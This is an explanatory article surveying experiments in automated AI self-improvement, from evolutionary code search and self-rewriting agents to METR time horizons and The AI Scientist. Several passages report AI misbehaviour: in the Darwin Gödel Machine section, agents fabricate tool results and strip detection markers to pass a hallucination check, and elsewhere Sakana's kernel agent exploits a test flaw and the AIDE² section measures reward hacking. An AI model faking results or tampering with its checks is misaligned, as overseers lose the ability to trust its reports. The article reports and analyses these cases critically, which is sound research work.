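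When the system admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%, with little difference between rewards based on true outputs and rewards based on agreement among the model's own answers. Without that check, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward, including the one based on true outputs. The model had filled its training set with programs whose output could change from one run to the next, so there was no stable right answer to reward. In a simple invented language where every program has exactly one output, accuracy without the check stayed near its starting level when rewards were based on true outputs, but still collapsed when they were based on agreement.

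Pu and colleagues then let some of the faulty programs through, with rewards based on the model's own judgment. Admitting 20% of them did little harm, but admitting 40% cut accuracy from 67% to 0.4%. A broader average that included other kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse. With a strict check, however, fewer than 1% of the model's new problems qualified late in training, and learning stalled once the model had used up the old ones.

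A reliable evaluator doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. Chen and colleagues describe a coding experiment in which a model trained on real test results improved over successive rounds before its performance collapsed, sometimes to nearly zero. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the ranking suggests, which is that a reliable evaluator, used at the right point, helps a loop keep improving for longer. The evaluator's reliability is a poor guide to how much the model will gain at first.

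### What people still decided

These experiments automate the production of training data and feedback, which used to take a great deal of human work. R-Zero's Challenger writes 8,000 candidate questions in each round. People still designed the method, including the form of the problems, the formula for the rewards and the rule about three to seven matching answers. They also supplied the benchmarks that revealed the harm done in the fourth round, which R-Zero's own majority votes would not have shown. Because the models had at most 14 billion weights, the results are only indirect evidence about training frontier models.

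Recursive self-improvement would require getting better at training models, but a loop can also improve a model without making anyone better at training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, call this "scientific amnesia" in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*. They have in mind companies that keep retraining a model while rediscovering the same settings and repeating the same mistakes.

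One experiment compared five ways of choosing the settings for each round of training. One picked settings at random, one followed a fixed cautious schedule, and the most elaborate had a small language model propose settings based on a record of earlier results. After three rounds of training on coding problems, only the fixed schedule had a higher peak score than in the first round. The other four methods, including the language model, had lower peak scores.

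This is weak evidence for amnesia, because each method had a single run and the scores came from training, not from a held-out test. The rounds also used problems of different difficulty, so a lower score may only mean harder problems. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to three runs per method, the fixed schedule showed no change and they found no statistically significant difference between any two methods. They present their work as a way to detect the problem, and recommend that companies measure whether each round of training makes the next one easier.

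## Optimising code and training algorithms against a fixed score

Faster training code or a better training algorithm can help every later model, whereas training a model on its own answers improves only that model. Such work is also easy to score, because researchers can time the code and benchmark the model that an algorithm produces.

### How evolutionary program search works

Many of these systems use a method modelled on natural selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known one, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. Suppose an engineer wants a faster program for multiplying large tables of numbers. The search would go like this:

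1. The engineer writes a description of the task, a simple program that already works, and an evaluator that can score any program of this kind.
2. The system takes one of the better programs in its database as a parent and puts it in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes an edit, such as splitting the tables into blocks of a different size.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, checks that its answers are right and times it.
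5. If the program is correct and ranks high enough, it joins the database and can become a parent itself. Otherwise the system drops it.
6. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Always building on the highest-scoring program can leave the search stuck on a mediocre approach. The fastest program so far may be a finely tuned version of that approach, while a better approach starts out slow and needs several edits to overtake it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two remedies. AlphaEvolve can run several separate populations of programs, called islands, or it can keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

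AlphaEvolve uses two of Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program. A fast model generates many ideas, and a stronger one makes fewer but better suggestions. The search improves the program but does not change the models.

### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), lists several results already in use. The system found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip and sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine inside language models, by up to 32.5%.

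In the result closest to self-improvement, AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini by 23%, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on an AI chip over and over.

Those two figures imply that the kernel had taken about 5% of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, so it saves 19%. If the kernel's share of training time was f, the total saving is 0.19 × f, and setting that equal to 1% gives f ≈ 5%. (If "23%" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, the share is a little over 4%.) Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%. On a three-month training run, the 1% saving comes to about a day.

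AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so in a sense it sped up the training of its own successor. But finishing a day earlier makes the next Gemini better at proposing edits only if Google uses the saved time to make a stronger model. The time saved for engineers may matter more. According to Google DeepMind, optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, which applied Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. The Google engineer Tamulevičius has since announced that the system is generally available to Google's cloud customers.

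### Speeding up training code

Anthropic runs a speed test in which Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52× figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that experts have already tuned can be improved much less. Comparing the models is more informative, since each started from the same code.

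The human figure also covers only one working day, and people can achieve more when they have longer. In an open contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, entrants compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. By late 2025 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, a fifteenfold speed-up, by building on each other's entries over many months.

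Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, automated this kind of tinkering in March 2026 with a small program called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text it wasn't trained on. Over about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These changes also helped when Karpathy applied them to a larger model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That 11% gain is far smaller than fiftyfold.

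In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how fast researchers work rather than how fast their programs run. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave people eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). It randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how either compares with having no AI.

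### Searching for a better training algorithm

A better training algorithm can produce a better model, whereas faster code produces the same model sooner. But testing each candidate algorithm takes a full training run. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, built POISE, a system that searches for better training algorithms, starting from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

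In their set-up, GRPO has the model answer each problem eight times and compares the answers with each other. Each answer gets an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of eight answers is right and earns 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

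In each cycle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reads the records of earlier attempts, proposes a change to the algorithm and writes the code. The system checks that the code matches the proposal, uses it to train a small maths model on 5,000 problems, and tests that model on six benchmarks. Gemini then writes a diagnosis of what went right or wrong, which it can use in later proposals.

One of the discovered algorithms fixed a flaw in how an earlier variant, found by the same search, scored answers. For example, suppose a badly formatted answer earns −1, a properly formatted wrong answer 0, and a correct one 1. A group with four badly formatted answers and four properly formatted wrong ones then averages −0.5. The wrong answers are above average, so training encourages them. The new algorithm averages only the properly formatted answers, so badly formatted ones no longer make wrong answers look better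 than average.

The best of 63 new algorithms raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%.

That is 13 problems instead of eight. AIME 2025 makes up one fifth of the overall score, so those five extra problems account for about 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. On two of the other five benchmarks, the new algorithm did very slightly worse than GRPO. The search also used the overall score to decide which algorithms to develop further, so this was not strictly a held-out test. With 64 candidates and such small competitions, some of the improvement is probably luck. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of training limited follow-up trials and that they haven't established whether the discoveries carry over to other kinds of task.

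A person can also steer POISE's search in ordinary language. When told to favour algorithms that produce shorter answers, POISE found one that cut the average answer length by 29% and still scored 51.7 overall.

### How much the search design matters

POISE's records are evidence that keeping weak candidates can help a search. The system developed three parents at once in each round. In 11 of the 21 rounds that Xia and colleagues could compare, the strongest descendant did not come from the highest-scoring parent. The eventual winner descended from an algorithm that a search keeping only improvements would have discarded, because it scored 44.2 and the original GRPO scored 47.8.

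*CodeEvolve* (2025) tests how much search design matters by comparing whole systems. It presents an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve and runs it against two competing systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with matched settings and budgets. CodeEvolve did better on six of nine problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine. The experiments included open-weight models.

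Good search design can therefore make up for some of the advantage of a stronger model, at least on some problems. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less controlled than the one with the two rivals, because it relies on results Google had already published. An experiment would have to vary both the harness and the model on the same tasks to show whether the harness matters as much as the model. Engineers can also use this kind of search to improve the harness itself, as in a system called AIDE².

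### METR's time horizon

A fiftyfold speed-up and five extra competition problems are hard to compare because they have no common unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides one by measuring tasks by how long they take a human expert. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an AI system can run unattended.

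METR hires professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, for illustration, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

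*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original March 2025 paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

| Model | Date of model or reading | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
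| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The Mythos Preview figure is only a lower bound because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, the test needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, reports that the set had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR came to consider any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

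Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer. It had timed people on only five of those and was already relying on estimates for the rest.

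METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is the source of the reading for GPT-6 Astra. It adds much longer tasks, again with estimated human times, and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remain weaker on work that calls for judgment.

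Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a reading of 40 hours into anything from 17 to 92.

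Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Part of the jump from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 was therefore easier than it looks. The later rise from 1.5 to 12 hours, three doublings in about a year, was entirely in the range where difficulty rises steadily.

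METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have clear criteria that a program can check, whereas ordinary work depends on background knowledge and other people. Its two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-style estimates are therefore much longer than the horizons for real work. At 80% reliability, he puts them at 33 times the horizon that OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. He extrapolates from a general index of benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but METR's own findings on messier tasks would lead us to expect a gap in this direction.

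### Who chooses the goal and the score

In all of these cases, someone other than the AI system chose the goal and decided how to score it. Google's engineers picked the kernel, Anthropic wrote the correctness checks, and Xia and colleagues set the weights of the six benchmarks.

This can be the slowest part of the work. Google DeepMind could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but finding a good set-up can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They recognised many of those constraints only after seeing early results. Someone who asks for the tightest packing of circles in a square, for example, may not think to forbid tiny overlaps until the search returns a record that depends on them.

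A flawed evaluator can also show a speed-up where there is none. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote kernels for Nvidia chips, and reported that many ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than the code it was meant to replace. Sakana then confirmed that its agent had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory, which let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the calculation. The company withdrew the affected claims and began strengthening the test.

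## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's harness is a program, so an agent that can edit other software can also edit its own harness. Systems that do this use much the same loop as AlphaEvolve, and they judge changes by the agent's benchmark score instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a deliberately simple coding agent. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite a file, but only the whole file at once. The system keeps an archive of this agent and its working descendants, and repeats five steps:

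1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own harness.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

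The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has three such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so its chance is almost as good. This turned out to be useful, because the line leading to the best agent twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents.

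Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 rewrites, the share of tasks it solved had risen from 20% to 50%. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51% of the same tasks. The rewrites were changes a good engineer might make. One let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. Another made it try again if its fix was empty or changed only test files.

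The 50% comes from tasks that also guided the search, so tests on other benchmarks and models are more informative. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The evolved agent's code also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising that model's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. A second agent, evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini, transferred less well. With either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point.

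They also ran versions of the system with one feature changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points, so at most the other 11 points of the full system's gain came from agents becoming better at rewriting agents. Some of those 11 points may have come from extra spending, because the full run cost about $22,000 and this comparison run about $10,000. In the full system, 51% of rewrites produced an agent that could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing, which is more direct evidence of better editing.

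The system could also cheat. When its prompt grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result without running anything, for instance reporting that six tests had passed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the system try to fix this problem. They put special markers in the log of each real tool call, and counted a call as made up if the markers appeared in Claude's own text. One agent reached a perfect score after two rewrites by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them. The agents could not see the checking code in this experiment, and they cheated more often when they could.

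The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at rewriting agents. This is plausible because both involve programming, but it isn't guaranteed. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and their potential for self-improvement. Their system judges an agent by how well its descendants perform.

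### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine used handwritten instructions for diagnosing failures, which its agents could not change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up done partly at Meta, made this part of the system editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code. It could not change the underlying model, the tasks or the scoring. In the main experiments, it also could not change the rule for choosing which agents to modify next.

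On coding tasks, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The change matters more for other kinds of work, where skill at the task is little evidence of skill at rewriting agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had hyperagents predict whether AI conferences had accepted particular papers, and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Accuracy on the papers rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The starting agent scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise overstates the improvement. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

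The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero on both tasks. After the researchers rewrote its instructions by hand for each task, it reached 59% and 0.348. The hyperagents' lead over this version was not statistically significant, so the editable procedure saved people the work of adapting the system but did not clearly improve on their manual changes.

Some meta agents also changed how they kept records. One added a program to track scores across generations. Another recorded in its notes that one version had judged papers too harshly, that a later version was more balanced but less accurate, and that the next version should combine their strengths.

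### How AIDE² works

AIDE² applies this approach to an agent that does AI research tasks, which are closer to AI R&D than fixing bugs is. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results. All five authors work at Weco AI, and the human-built agent in their comparisons is a research agent the company sells, so Weco benefits if either agent looks good.

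The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to improve. It may have to train a more accurate model, find a better method for a programming-contest puzzle, or improve another agent's harness. It tries one edit after another until its budget runs out, then submits one solution.

The outer loop improves the research agent. A second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one so far. The new version then works through all the inner-loop tasks and replaces the old one only if its average grade is higher.

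Each task has a public score, which the research agent sees while it works, and a private score, which determines its grade. If the task is to predict house prices, for example, the agent learns after each edit how accurate its predictions were for one set of houses. The system then grades its submitted solution on other houses. An agent that tunes its solutions to quirks of the first set will get a high public score and a low private one. The separation made a practical difference, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the previous best agent on the public score.

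Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers both model use and running solutions, so a rewrite can improve results only by using the money better. For example, the starting agent put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run on two of the test benchmarks. Since model providers charge by the amount of text, the savings could pay for more attempts.

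The final agent also searched for solutions differently. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts could come from one early draft. The final agent chose among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. It favoured strategies that had done well but still tried the others, and every five steps it applied a different strategy to its best solution.

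### What the rewrites achieved

In the main run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. In two other complete runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

Some acceptances are likely by luck alone. If no rewrite made any difference and the grades varied only by chance, the second agent would have a 1/2 chance of beating the first, the third would have a 1/3 chance of beating both, and so on. For 100 agents, the expected number of accepted rewrites would be 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. Real rewrites often make an agent worse, which would lower that number. Still, two or four acceptances are weak evidence of progress, and even seven would not be extraordinary.

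Tests on four other benchmarks, which were not used in the selection, are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues compared the starting agent, the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85 (the last accepted), and the human-built agent. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent 47 | Agent 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
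| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The rewrites clearly improved on the starting agent, so the rise can't all be luck. Agent 85's advantage over the human-built agent is less consistent. It is large on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent, but small on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. Agents 47 and 85 found the same kind of improvement every time, while the other two agents found a comparable one at most once. Between steps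 47 and 85, only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose, so most of the general improvement came in the first half of the run.

Another experiment provides some evidence that the harness can matter as much as the model. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with agent 85's harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting harness. One reason is that 48 runs with the starting harness ended early because the prompt had grown too long for the model to read. On MLE-Bench, the new harness gave Fable 5 no clear gain.

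Srikanth and colleagues also found less reward hacking in the later agents. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, a kind of task not used in the selection, and then put the kernels into code that trains real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was faster in isolation but crashed during training or lost more than half of its speed-up there. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for agent 47 and 32% for agent 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. Each agent had 38 cases, so the drop between agents 47 and 85 is a difference of three cases. The measure also counts kernels that were written without any cheating but didn't work well in a new setting.

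The experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is a reminder, added to every prompt that asks for code, that a private test will score the solution. Another rewrite fixed a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one crashed. The fix was helpful, but it also means an agent's code could affect how the system graded it. Part of the rise in the grade may therefore come from the fixed scoring rather than better research.

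### How recursive the systems are

In the main AIDE² run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, so the run was not recursive in the strict sense. Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive because each accepted agent became the one edited in the next step. Any engineer who keeps revising the same program also meets this weaker condition.

The human-built agent also ran on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Neither model's weights changed, and neither loop could alter the rule that the highest grade wins.

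Changing a model's weights would not by itself make a system more recursive. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that attacks a model to find safety weaknesses, trains it to resist the attacks, and starts again with the new version. The paper calls this loop recursive only in a "bounded, operational sense", because the search procedure and the evaluation stay the same from round to round.

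| System | What changes | What makes the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's harness | The evolving agent, following another model's proposals |
| Hyperagents | The harness, including the improvement procedure | The evolving agent |
| AIDE², main run | The research agent's harness | A human-built agent that stays the same |
| ReSI | The model's weights | An automated procedure that stays the same |

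### Do improved agents make better improvers?

A single rising curve can't show that improvement is compounding. A chart of the best score so far never goes down. An improver that never gets better can still produce a long rise: the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 39% on SWE-bench when its starting agent made every edit, and the AIDE² curve came from a single unchanging improver.

A convincing test would take improvers from successive generations and give each the same starting agent, model and budget. If the first improver added five points on a held-out test, the second six and the third seven and a half, improvement would be compounding. If each added five, the system would have produced better agents but would not have become better at improving them. The starting agent has to be the same because later improvers normally work on better agents, where the easy gains have already been made.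 Compounding gains would also have to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

Hyperagents provide the strongest positive result so far. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, stopped them from changing further, and gave each 50 attempts to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad maths problems. The resulting agents reached a median accuracy of 63%, while those built by the original meta agent stayed at zero. To check what made the difference, the researchers transferred only the evolved meta agent, which gave 62%, and then only the evolved task agent, which gave 10%.

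The evolved meta agents were therefore better at making improvements, at least in this setting. But the size of the gap is misleading, because the starting agent again scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. Much of the evolved meta agents' advantage could come from reliably fixing basic problems like this.

In a longer experiment, the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves. After 200 rounds, systems that began with evolved hyperagents reached 64%, and systems that began from scratch reached 61%. With five runs of each, the difference was not statistically significant. Starting with an evolved improver seems to help early on, but the other systems had largely caught up by the end. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

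Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar comparison, called the ignition test. They put agent 47 in charge of the outer loop in three runs and the human-built agent in charge of three others. Every run started by rewriting agent 47 and lasted 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with agent 47 in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The runs led by agent 47 levelled off after about 20 steps and the others after about 40, which could mean that agent 47 improves agents faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because the results varied too much between runs. The test also measured only the grade that guided the search, not performance on other benchmarks.

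More runs would help, but detecting a small difference between improvers takes a great many. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs per improver is 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)². If the standard deviation were 0.01 and the true difference were 0.005, each improver would need about 64 runs. Srikanth and colleagues describe the cost of a decisive test as prohibitive.

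## Agents that carry out whole AI research projects

AIDE² and the other self-rewriting agents worked on tasks for which people had already defined a score. A research project also involves deciding what to test, designing experiments, interpreting the results and writing them up. Since 2024, several teams have built systems that do most or all of this. People still took part in every project, so it matters who chose the problem, who defined success and who checked the outcome.

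### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI and university researchers introduced The AI Scientist in a 2024 preprint. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, describe both the original system and a later version that can start without any code written by people. The later version works in four phases:

1. Ideas. A language model proposes hypotheses within a field that the user names, with a plan for testing each one. It searches a database of academic papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
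2. Experiments. The system gets a basic version of the experiment working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. It tries many variants at each stage, and a language model picks the best one to build on.
3. Writing. The system drafts a conference paper with charts and citations.
4. Review. An AI reviewer scores the paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

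The whole process takes between a few hours and about 15 hours. The original version was less reliable. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that coding errors prevented five of the system's twelve ideas from running. One experiment was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout.

The AI reviewer, called the Automated Reviewer, uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews and combine them into a verdict. Lu and colleagues compared its verdicts on papers from 2025 with the decisions of ICLR, a leading AI conference. Their human benchmark was an earlier experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, where two committees judged the same papers independently. The Automated Reviewer and the human committee both scored 66% on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected ones.

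They made opposite kinds of mistake, however:

| Papers that the real conference had | Approved by a second human committee | Approved by the Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Rejected | 17% | 52% |

The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences. But a reviewer that approves half of rejected papers is a weak safeguard for a system that can produce a paper overnight. This error rate also weakens the paper's finding that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models, because the Automated Reviewer scored those papers.

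In a better test, the team submitted three AI-written papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on disappointing results in deep learning, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of its papers met the main conference's standard.

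The Automated Reviewer rejected all three papers under its usual conference standard, according to the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. With instructions adjusted for a workshop, it approved only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. Picking one of the three at random would have had a one in three chance of giving the same result.

One success in three attempts overstates how often the system works. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system generated about 40 ideas for the workshop, and people chose three. The system carried out each project several times, and people submitted the best paper from each set without editing the ideas, code or text. Yamada and colleagues wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and did not measure how often it would.

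The accepted paper tested a way of helping neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways and found that it did not work. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so a network could have answered many test questions from memory. One of the paper's claims also contradicted its chart. The workshop reviewers mainly asked for better justification of the method and more varied experiments. They approved a paper with a serious flaw in its data, which also sometimes happens with papers written by people.

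*ScientistOne* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports an audit of results from this version of The AI Scientist. When the auditors reran the programs, the score matched the paper's in five of 12 cases. At least two of the seven mismatches came from a setting that differed in the rerun. Some newer systems check their work earlier. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), an AI critic reviews each stage, checking among other things whether the idea is new and whether it improves on the best published result.

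### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. One problem is how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and trains a stronger model.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents worked on this problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe it in full in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher, a model with half a billion weights, labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the student, a model with four billion weights, learned from those labels. The aim was to find a training method that would make the student better than its teacher.

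The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student with 64.6% accuracy has recovered 23% of the 20-point gap, and one with 79.4% accuracy has recovered 97%.

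Wen and colleagues reported that two researchers recovered 23% of the gap after spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, while nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. The agents proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

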